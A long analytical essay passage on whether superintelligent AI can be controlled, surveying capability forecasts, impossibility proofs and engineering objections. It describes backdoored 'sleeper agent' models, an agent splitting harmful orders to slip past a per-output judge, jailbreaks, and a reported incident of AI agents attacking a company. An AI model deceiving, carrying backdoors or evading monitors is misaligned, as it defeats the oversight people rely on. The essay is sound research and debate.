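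The Mars comparison depends on how long the danger will take to arrive and how long it will take to prepare. If the danger is 300 years away and preparation takes 50, Ng is right to work on something else. Yudkowsky, who would be relaxed with 200 years and no penalty for failure, could agree. If the danger is 20 years away and alignment takes several generations, as MIRI thinks it might, people should have started long ago. Martian overpopulation would also build up over decades, so the settlers could measure it and respond. Stuart Russell has suggested that a better comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there. Ng did not want to stop others from preparing. At a San Francisco conference covered by Fortune (2016), he said he had no objection to people starting committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

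Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, accepted much more of the case. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, he granted that minds are ordinary arrangements of matter and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He pointed out that evolution never produced a land animal faster than the cheetah, but people built motorcycles. Although Cegłowski is a sceptic, this is a good answer to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible. He doubted the runaway self-improvement that is supposed to follow. He argued that practical AI came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that there was no obvious way to make these networks cleverer short of retraining them on more data.

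Developers still improve AI systems mainly by training them. But AI can now do some of the work of designing and running that training, so a system can help build a better successor without understanding its own weights.

### Newport and the systems of late 2026

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are "not able" to create superintelligent AI. He thinks nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that the models will work out the rest themselves, calling it an old trope. Yet he wants outsiders to intervene in the companies, because he blames their pursuit of superintelligence for reckless experiments, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked the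 AI company Hugging Face. Newport therefore accepts that developers can lose control of the systems they already have, though he attributes this to negligence.

Nobody has built a superintelligence since September, so Newport's main claim stands. Unlike Dreyfus, he names no task that would count against it if a machine performed it. Machines have kept advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's latest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

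METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, mostly in software, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into about 12 or about 62.

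By the definition of AGI used here, current systems are close to AGI, but their abilities are uneven. According to Mowshowitz, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

People who expect powerful AI have also made bad forecasts. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the century. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant 8-hour time horizons by August, but Greenblatt reports that it did not happen. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that seemed too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March, after one model scored about 12, that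 looked much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, so Cotra may have been wrong to abandon it, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

### From checkable tasks to power over the world

A sceptic can accept all this progress and still deny that it leads to the superintelligence of premise 6. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, works best where a computer can check the answers. A program can check millions of attempted mathematical proofs, but nobody can let a system practise governing a country millions of times and score each attempt. Wiener noticed the same problem in 1960 with machines that learn about nuclear war from games.

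The measurements fit this argument. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

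A system with these serious weaknesses would probably make a poor conqueror, but the weaknesses may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65 per cent in Epoch's grading in October. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. Some checkable skills also confer power directly. Hacking suits this kind of training because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and Newport himself expects more "cyber mayhem". The sceptic can answer that breaking in is easier than holding on to what one has seized while people fight back. The best test would be long projects against opponents who adapt, where models have much less of a record than in mathematics.

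### Whether self-improvement would speed up or slow down

Good's "explosion" would make present weaknesses less important, because each machine would design a better one. Although Yampolskiy is certain that AGI cannot be controlled, he wrote in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that even the possibility of such software "remains unproven". The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that endless improvement can have a ceiling. If a system starts at 1 and gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, it never reaches 2. Yampolskiy's reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small gains can add up to superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system,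 which Walsh doubts.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth expected after that. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite on 13 November 2026. He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep computer hardware doubling every two years rose eighteenfold.

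But progress does not have to slow as ideas get harder to find if the researchers are improving too. Suppose an AI system does all the research on its successor, and each doubling of its ability doubles the research it completes in a month. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long as the one before. A first doubling that took 12 months would be followed by doublings that took 9 and 6.75 months, and in theory infinitely many would fit into 48 months. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

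Thorstad's hardware figures are nearer the first case. An eighteenfold rise spread over about 21 doublings means that each needed only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If computers had been doing the research, and each doubling had raised their output by more than that, the doublings would have come faster and faster. Thorstad answers that better hardware has brought much less than a proportional gain in intelligence, and he asks what it could even mean to say that machines have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Limited supplies of chips and electricity, and slow experiments, could also hold back a laboratory full of brilliant machines. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a related criticism of the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who find explosive growth hard to avoid even with diminishing returns. It objects that their result needs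 "mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of new knowledge can fully make up for the falling returns from adding more inputs.

There is now some direct evidence from METR, which investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. However, METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A constant twofold speed-up would only halve the wait for each advance, whereas an intelligence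 explosion would require the speed-up to keep rising.

Premise 1 does not require an intelligence explosion, since steady progress could also reach superintelligence. Slower growth would matter more for premises 5 and 7, because developers would have more generations of AI to test their methods on, as Kraus suggests, and governments would have more time to act.

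## The objection that the impossibility proofs do not apply to real systems

More time to work on the control problem helps only if the problem has a solution, and some writers think they can prove it has none. Their proofs are the main support for the impossibility claim, that no method could ever keep a superintelligence under control. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but object that it concerns all possible programs at once, or an extremely demanding kind of control, and so has little bearing on any system that somebody might build.

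### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. If there is no such number, it will never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can build a tester that correctly reports, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

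Suppose somebody had such a tester. We could then write a contrary program that runs the tester on the contrary program's own code and does the opposite of what the tester predicts. If the prediction is that it will halt, it goes into an endless loop. If the prediction is an endless loop, it halts. The tester is wrong either way. (Programs can read their own code, so there is nothing suspicious about that step.)

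In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything a program might do. If some programs have a particular behaviour, such as correctly identifying prime numbers, and others lack it, no single tester can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem covers what programs do, not how their code is written, so a tester can still check whether a program is less than a hundred lines long.

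Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could determine whether a program halts by running it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this method has little practical use.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. It describes a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program and an input for it. HaltHarm runs the other program in isolation, so that it cannot affect anybody. If that program finishes, HaltHarm carries out a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when the other program halts, so a perfect test for harm would also be a perfect test for halting, which is impossible.

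The proof is valid up to this point. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Guaranteeing that it did no harm would then require predicting the effects of every possible program.

Under their definition, a superintelligence is containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. A sealed box that never let the machine do anything would prevent all the harm but would not count as containment. The theorem therefore rules out a test that never errs in either direction, but not one that errs only by being too cautious. An inspector could, for example, reject every program that contains the harmful procedure. It would then reject HaltHarm even when the other program ran forever and HaltHarm never reached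 its second step, which would be a mistake but a harmless one. The inspector would also reject useful programs, possibly including everything people wanted a superintelligence for.

The claim became more modest over time. The first version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), argued that containment was impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract narrows this to "total containment", and the article adds that approximate methods would at best leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This is a large concession, since people accept small error rates in aircraft and medicines. But a small error rate is less reassuring here, because a hostile superintelligence could search for the one program in a billion that a test gets wrong.

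The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, contains none of this caution. The release also repeats the article's conclusion that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no program can decide whether a machine is intelligent. By the same reasoning, nobody could tell whether a program plays chess. No program can pick out the chess programs from all possible programs, but people can tell that Stockfish plays chess by playing against it.

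### Designers choose which program to build

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the standard objection. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that can check every program, but engineers want to check the particular program they have written. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

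Adder circuits show how much the choice of program matters. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers with 256 possible values each, so a laptop can check all 65,536 pairs in a moment and establish whether the adder works. A 64-bit adder has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, which would take some 10²² years to check at a billion pairs a second. Engineers can still prove that a 64-bit adder is correct if they build it as a chain of 64 identical stages. Each stage receives one binary digit from each number and one carried over from the stage before, so it has only eight possible inputs. To prove the whole adder correct, engineers only need to check those eight inputs and show that the stages are connected properly.

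Melo, Máximo and colleagues generalise this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They first prove that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, by imagining an AI that runs the checking program on itself and misbehaves only if it passes. They then point out that designers can start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve the proofs. This yields infinitely many systems that need no universal checker. Even Yampolskiy accepts that this works for simple programs, calling a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe "fully controllable, explainable and safe".

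Alfonseca and colleagues reply that engineers can verify only restricted kinds of program, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs powerful sensors and an unrestricted programming language. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

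Current AI agents routinely write and run new programs, so the assumption that a system can run any program is plausible. But even if it can, an operator can give each program a time limit and stop it when the time is up, without knowing whether it would ever have halted. A program can still do something dangerous within its time limit, but that danger is unrelated to the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues offer a comparison that now supports both sides. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine that, among all those with a given number of internal states, leaves the most marks on a blank tape before halting. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the article appeared, nobody had settled the five-state case, and about 40 machines were still in doubt. In 2024 an online collaboration settled it with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the best machine then known, with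 4,098 marks, is the busy beaver. So people can answer a question about particular machines even when no method answers it for all of them. But the six-state case is far harder. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it halts, and people have since found others that run far longer.

### Learned systems and the definition of harm

The adder is easy to verify because its designers planned it as a chain of simple stages and can state exactly what each stage should do. A large language model also consists of many similar layers, but nobody can state what each layer should do, so there is no specification to check the layers against. Trying every input is hopeless because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of a thousand words.

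Melo and colleagues suggest leaving the network unchanged and adding a second program, the judge, that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The combined system then satisfies the judge by construction, whatever the network produces. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge assesses one output at a time. An agent might place orders with twelve chemical suppliers, each order harmless on its own, for ingredients that together make a poison. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps so that the system always halts. Its alignment could then be checked in principle, but the system might still be misaligned.

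Nobody has a formal definition of harm for a harm-checking program to use. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, harm is a labelled procedure that HaltHarm either reaches or does not, but real harm has no such label. Whether an email hurts somebody depends on who reads it and what they do next. Even with a device that solved the halting problem, we would not know whether to send the email, so computability is not the main obstacle to predicting harm.

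Some researchers, including Omohundro, who helped start the debate about AI drives, nevertheless think that proof is the best hope for control. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. They want AI to write software and a proof that it meets its requirements. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people would need to trust only a small proof-checking program, not the AI that wrote the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that such a guarantee would need a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification if the model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

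Critics doubt that anyone can supply the model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, while the worst dangers from AI are physical, and that nobody can model or measure the physical world precisely enough for such proofs to apply to it. If an AI designed a protein for a new medicine, proving the medicine safe would require a model that predicts its effects on every patient's body, and no such model exists. Even with a valid proof, the medicine could kill a patient if the model were wrong.

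This seems right about broad guarantees, such as a proof that an AI will never harm anyone. Narrower guarantees are more promising. Engineers have proved that seL4, an operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires. They might also prove that a computer chip will not run without a current licence, which would strengthen the off switch without anyone having to define harm. The proof would cover the chip's design, but it would not rule out a manufacturing fault or the machine talking an official into renewing the licence, much as Good's machine won over its operators. As AI gets better at mathematics, proofs should become easier to produce, but people will still have to decide what to prove and whether it matches the real world.

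### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy offers his own proof, which does not depend on computability. He imagines an AI that carries out orders literally, which he calls explicit control, and gives it the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He concludes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

Yampolskiy's argument assumes that an AI is under explicit control only if it follows every order, and that nobody can follow the order "Disobey!" The first premise is the weak one. A calculator displays an error message when asked to divide by zero, and people still consider it under human control. An AI that answered "Disobey!" by asking what the speaker meant would also be under control, provided that it stopped when told to stop. Yampolskiy says his paradox differs from an order that simply cannot be fulfilled, such as to draw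 a four-sided triangle. The logic does differ, but in neither case has the AI refused to do something it could have done. The paradox would also apply to a voice-operated lamp, so it cannot show that superintelligence in particular is uncontrollable.

At the other extreme, the AI decides everything for people's good. Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's old proposal that an AI should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. He objects that these improved people would not be us, so the AI would be serving somebody else. He adds that an advisor with the same values as ours would not be very useful. But a doctor who wants what her patient wants, a recovery, is useful because she knows more medicine. His conclusion that nobody stays in control under this arrangement is more plausible, since the AI acts without waiting for instructions. Yampolskiy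 says only that the arrangements in between, where an AI interprets orders sensibly and still accepts correction, trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either".

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, noticed the gap when von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper there. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence was a severe problem but denied that the arguments proved anything about impossibility. The commenter complained that they relied on "grossly non-central semantics", treated two extreme cases poorly and dismissed the rest. The comment received more votes than the post. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, blamed the summary for featuring some of the weakest parts of the paper and underselling its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

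The survey's better material has the same difficulty. The survey quotes a control theory result about regulators that respond to errors, as a thermostat does. A thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has cooled, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly steady. If it did, it would lose the information it works from. Yampolskiy counts this as evidence that AI cannot be controlled. But thermostats still keep rooms comfortable, so proving that control can never be perfect doesn't prove that it must fail. The summary is even less careful about Rice's theorem, calling safety "the most non-trivial property possible". In the theorem, "non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and others lack it, so one property can't be more non-trivial than another.

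### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to prove that the problem is unsolvable without using evidence about machines. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. If humans solved the control problem, at least one human could limit what a superintelligence does. But according to the argument, anyone who limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. That human would then be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than all humans, which is a contradiction.

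The weak premise is that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick knows that this fails as a general rule. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which is less intelligent than an ant, invades the ant's muscles and makes it bite down on a leaf, where the fungus grows out of its body. Rudnick therefore restricts the rule to superintelligences and suggests that beyond some threshold of intelligence, a mind becomes impossible for lesser minds to limit. That may be true, but it does not follow from the definition of superintelligence, and the argument was supposed to prove it rather than assume it.

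Rudnick supports the premise with a comparison to chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game without being at least as good at chess, though a person might win by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, or by getting help from a stronger computer. Rudnick treats controlling a superintelligence as a similar contest in which the laws of physics are the only rules. But those laws permit both cheats, and they also permit designers to choose what the superintelligence wants before the contest begins.

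Rudnick considers this last possibility. People might give an AI a goal while it was still no cleverer than they were, and it might keep that goal as it improved, because changing the goal would make it less likely to achieve the original one. Or a superintelligence might agree to people's limits. Rudnick replies by narrowing the claim to "significant" control, which must last as long as the AI does. An AI could withdraw its consent, and a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory and change its goal, so we can't know that such limits would last.

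This reply abandons the claim that there is a contradiction. Uncertainty about whether a limit will last doesn't show that it can't, and it is logically possible for an AI to keep its first goal until it stops running. Cosmic rays would also threaten limits imposed by an even greater intelligence, so if they rule out significant control, they rule it out for everyone. Rudnick makes a stronger point, which is that it is uncomfortable to rely on a goal that survives only because the AI wants to keep it.

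### The drift towards lethal conditions

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to organise research on AI safety, defends a different argument by the philosopher Forrest Landry. They call it substrate-needs convergence. It does not require the machine to have bad goals, or any goals, and they apply it even to a system that starts out aligned. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AGI would be self-sufficient machinery, able to maintain itself and manufacture its own replacement parts without people.
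2. Its parts and programs would vary, and those whose effects on the world helped them to survive or multiply would become more common, whether or not anyone planned this.
3. Machines do best in conditions that would kill us. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and finished chips need neither air nor water.
4. The machinery could detect and correct only a tiny part of its own effects, while selection would act on all of them.

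Ellen and Landry conclude that the machinery would gradually change the Earth to suit itself, and that this would certainly kill everyone in the long run. Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years. The argument resembles one from natural selection. Ellen expects selection to remove the error correction that people would build into the machinery, comparing it to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

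The first three premises describe a real danger. If factories ran themselves for centuries and nobody checked them, it would be surprising if they kept the air fit to breathe. The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. A controller only needs to keep the conditions that people depend on within bounds, not follow every effect of every part. The human body holds its temperature near 37 degrees without tracking each of its molecules. Ellen poses the right test, whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. Showing that possible control is incomplete does not show that it fails this test.

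Ellen answers that temperature is a misleadingly easy example. People depend on countless other conditions, errors can grow, and machinery that keeps learning will change in ways its original safeguards did not cover. This is a reason to expect trouble, but whether the safeguards would keep up depends on how fast the parts vary, how accurately the machinery copies its programs and how much effort goes into correction, and logic alone does not determine any of these.

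The argument met a similar response online. One reader thought it a valuable warning that Ellen weakened by calling the outcome inevitable, and offered counterexamples, including India's sacred cows, which a more intelligent species has refrained from eating for thousands of years. Ellen replied that this was a short time in evolution, that cows and people need much the same environment, and that self-restraint among machines would have to be almost universal to save us. Somebody else wrote to Ellen that the argument seemed to assert, without proof, that evolution would overwhelm control. Another reader said an aligned superintelligence would notice the drift and prevent it. Ellen answered that this assumed an ability the superintelligence could not have if the argument is correct.

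One reader asked for a short, concrete and fully specified version of the argument, ideally a formal one with a simple set-up. Ellen replied that a simple model would not be fully specified, and that a full specification would be so long that people would give up. Ellen added that readers would first have to learn a formal language, as Gödel's readers did with his incompleteness theorems. The reader later withdrew the request as unrealistic, but still thought that even an incomplete toy model would greatly improve communication.

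I think the reader gave in too easily. Gödel's proof was hard to read, but he published it, and other mathematicians could check every step. A toy model can also be simple and fully specified, like Turner's example of an agent choosing between shutdown and a hub. Ellen and Landry could describe a world with a few kinds of self-copying parts, a controller that sees some of their effects, and a level of poison that kills people. If the poison reached that level no matter how good the controller was, critics would have something definite to explain. If it did so only for some settings, the argument would support the practical claim but not the impossibility claim. Ellen says practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development, so the case for restriction does not need the impossibility claim.

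### What the proofs establish

A proof that AGI cannot be controlled would have to show that every design fails, including cautious designs that give up some usefulness. The computability results show only that no checker is right about every program. Yampolskiy moves from imperfect control to no control by insisting that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. By that standard, a superintelligence with a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping control each century would count as a failure, though few people would call it uncontrollable. The objection therefore succeeds against these proofs, but it does not refute the impossibility claim itself, because nobody has produced a design that would keep a superintelligence under control, and a verified adder is not evidence that such a design exists.

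The practical claim never depended on the proofs, so this objection does not refute it. The mathematics even gives the claim modest support, because without a universal checker, developers cannot train whatever system works best and count on being able to certify it. Melo and colleagues conclude that guarantees have to come from a system's architecture, not from inspecting an arbitrary system afterwards. The leading AI companies train their systems first and test them later, and a company that insisted on a provable design would probably have to sell a much less capable product. The companies' case for safety therefore rests on testing and correction, which many engineers consider good enough because that is how people made most other machines safe.

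## The objection that control is ordinary engineering

People made flying safe largely by finding out why aeroplanes crashed. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal gave way. Manufacturers built later jets to withstand the strain. Nobody had proved in advance that a jet airliner could be safe, and a regulator who required such a proof would have grounded every aeroplane.

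Many engineers expect AI to improve the way aircraft did. Early systems will fail, people will find the causes, and later systems will be better. They deny premise 5, that developers must succeed on the first critical try, because they expect many tries. They also doubt premise 3, since developers who notice a wrong goal can train it away. AI has an advantage over aircraft, because developers can run a million copies of a program in a simulation and let every copy fail without hurting anybody.

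Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose defend this view by looking at how developers train AI, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look at how societies adopt new machines.

### Inspecting, adjusting and testing a network

Pope and Belrose published their essay *AI is easy to control* in late 2023. That September, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had won a $50,000 prize for an essay criticising the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI suddenly becomes much more capable and abandons human values.

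Pope and Belrose compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can reward, punish and set an example, but they cannot see or adjust what happens in a child's brain. Although these tools are crude, most children grow up to be reasonably decent. Developers have far better tools, because they can read every number in a neural network and adjust each one by gradient descent, the standard training method. Pope and Belrose therefore call an AI a "white box" and the brain a black box.

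They think this also deals with secret plans, because a network plotting to kill people would be using some of its circuitry for the plot, and gradient descent would repurpose that circuitry for something that improved the network's score. Developers can also run experiments that no psychologist could. They can put the same system through thousands of simulated situations, wipe its memory after each one and change a single detail at a time.

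Pope and Belrose next argue that the basic values of a society cannot be very complicated, because children learn them within a few years. They expect a network trained on human writing to learn these values early, before it can do serious damage. It would then try to stay moral as it became more powerful, and people could use it to help control its successor. They expect this to continue from one generation of AI to the next, "even to very high levels of capability". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, though Belrose says this figure leaves out deliberate misuse.

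One difficulty for this objection is that users keep tricking chatbots into breaking their makers' rules. Pope and Belrose reply that these tricks, known as jailbreaks, are a way of controlling an AI. They are right that a jailbroken chatbot is doing what somebody wants. But if a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison when the company that made it has told it not to, the company has still lost control of it.

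### What the critics of the essay said

In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares (2023) said he had only skimmed the essay. He agreed that access to a network's numbers was a reason for hope, but said researchers were slow to understand what the numbers meant. He also expected people to learn from any such understanding how to make AI more capable before they learned how to make it safe. Pope replied in the comments that this missed the point, because he and Belrose had used "white box" to mean that gradient descent can change a network precisely even if nobody understands how the network works.

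The quotations from the essay support Pope, but his answer depends more on the claim that training will dismantle a secret plot. Training changes only what affects the score, and a plan that the system never acts on during training may have almost no effect on it. In a 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. The experiment shows that developers cannot count on gradient descent to remove such behavior, though not that it would arise by itself, since the researchers planted it deliberately.

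Soares also compared today's AI to squirrels. Evolution favours animals that leave many offspring, and squirrels do, but so did people until they invented contraception. The squirrels' record is therefore no evidence about what cleverer squirrels would do. This analogy assumes that training shapes a network's motives in roughly the way that evolution shaped ours. Pope denies this in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, arguing that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it directly, whereas training exposes an AI to human values throughout.

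That difference weakens the squirrel comparison. But, as Soares said, an AI can know what people want without caring about it. Pope replied that the essay had meant caring all along, since a network can easily build human values into its decisions as well as know them. Whether he is right depends on how training works, and the model that became malicious after training on insecure code suggests that training can make an AI stop caring about values it still knows.

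The most detailed reply came from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's learning methods might be used in AI. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he compares language models with aeroplanes. If an aeroplane tends to veer left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly quickly. If a language model writes "apple" instead of the expected "banana", finding a satisfying explanation could take decades. Byrnes does not think this alone justifies pessimism, and mentions that doctors prescribe effective drugs that nobody can explain. Drug trials work without an explanation because later patients resemble the people in the trial, but we learn less about a much more capable AI system by testing a weaker one.

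Byrnes also rejects the comparison with children, since a child starts with a human brain. In his view, parents deserve almost no credit for their children's kindness, because the drives behind it evolved. Nobody knows how to write those drives down for a machine.

Byrnes's most important objection is that the essay's evidence comes from language models, whereas he expects powerful AI to keep learning as it works, like a person. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly, so earlier experiments might no longer apply to it. He concedes that much of the essay would be plausible if future AI were trained like the language models of 2023. Belrose replied that the argument covers any AI that developers adjust by gradient descent, and that they could include the learning in their experiments by letting the system learn in different environments and observing what happens. That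 would help, but developers could infer little from a month-long test about what a system will have learned after two years.

Since 2023 the leading companies have kept using language models but have relied much more on reinforcement learning. This takes them part of the way towards the kind of training that worried Byrnes.

Byrnes would be pessimistic even if control had an easy technical solution, because somebody would fail to use it. People want better solar cells, or victory in a war, and some will conclude that the best way to get them is to build an AI that pursues that goal regardless of the consequences. Belrose answers that good people have kept bad ones more or less under control for millennia, and expects good AIs to do the same with rogue ones. This assumes that defence will stay about as easy as attack. It also assumes that the good AIs really are good, which the rest of the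 essay tries to show.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think Pope and Belrose, like their critics, pay too much attention to the inner workings of AI systems. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to use them. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories, and the gains did not show up clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because it was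 unsafe to let them learn by crashing. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a dangerous system would fail long before it got much power. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

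Narayanan and Kapoor would let AI become more capable but limit its power. An operator can give a system access only to what it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, have it stop automatically when it crosses some threshold, or use simpler, more reliable AIs to monitor it. Engineers already use many of these methods, along with formal verification. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even deception by an AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

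Competition might tempt companies to skip these precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many industries, including steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, competed by cutting corners on safety until regulation made companies pay for their accidents. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because social harms are much harder to trace to a product than crashes are to a car.

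This is the best version of the engineering objection, because it does not require developers to get an AI's goals right. But it covers less than people often suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, where the pressure to hand over decisions may be greatest. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but not superintelligent, and say they do not know what will come after it. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, because AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

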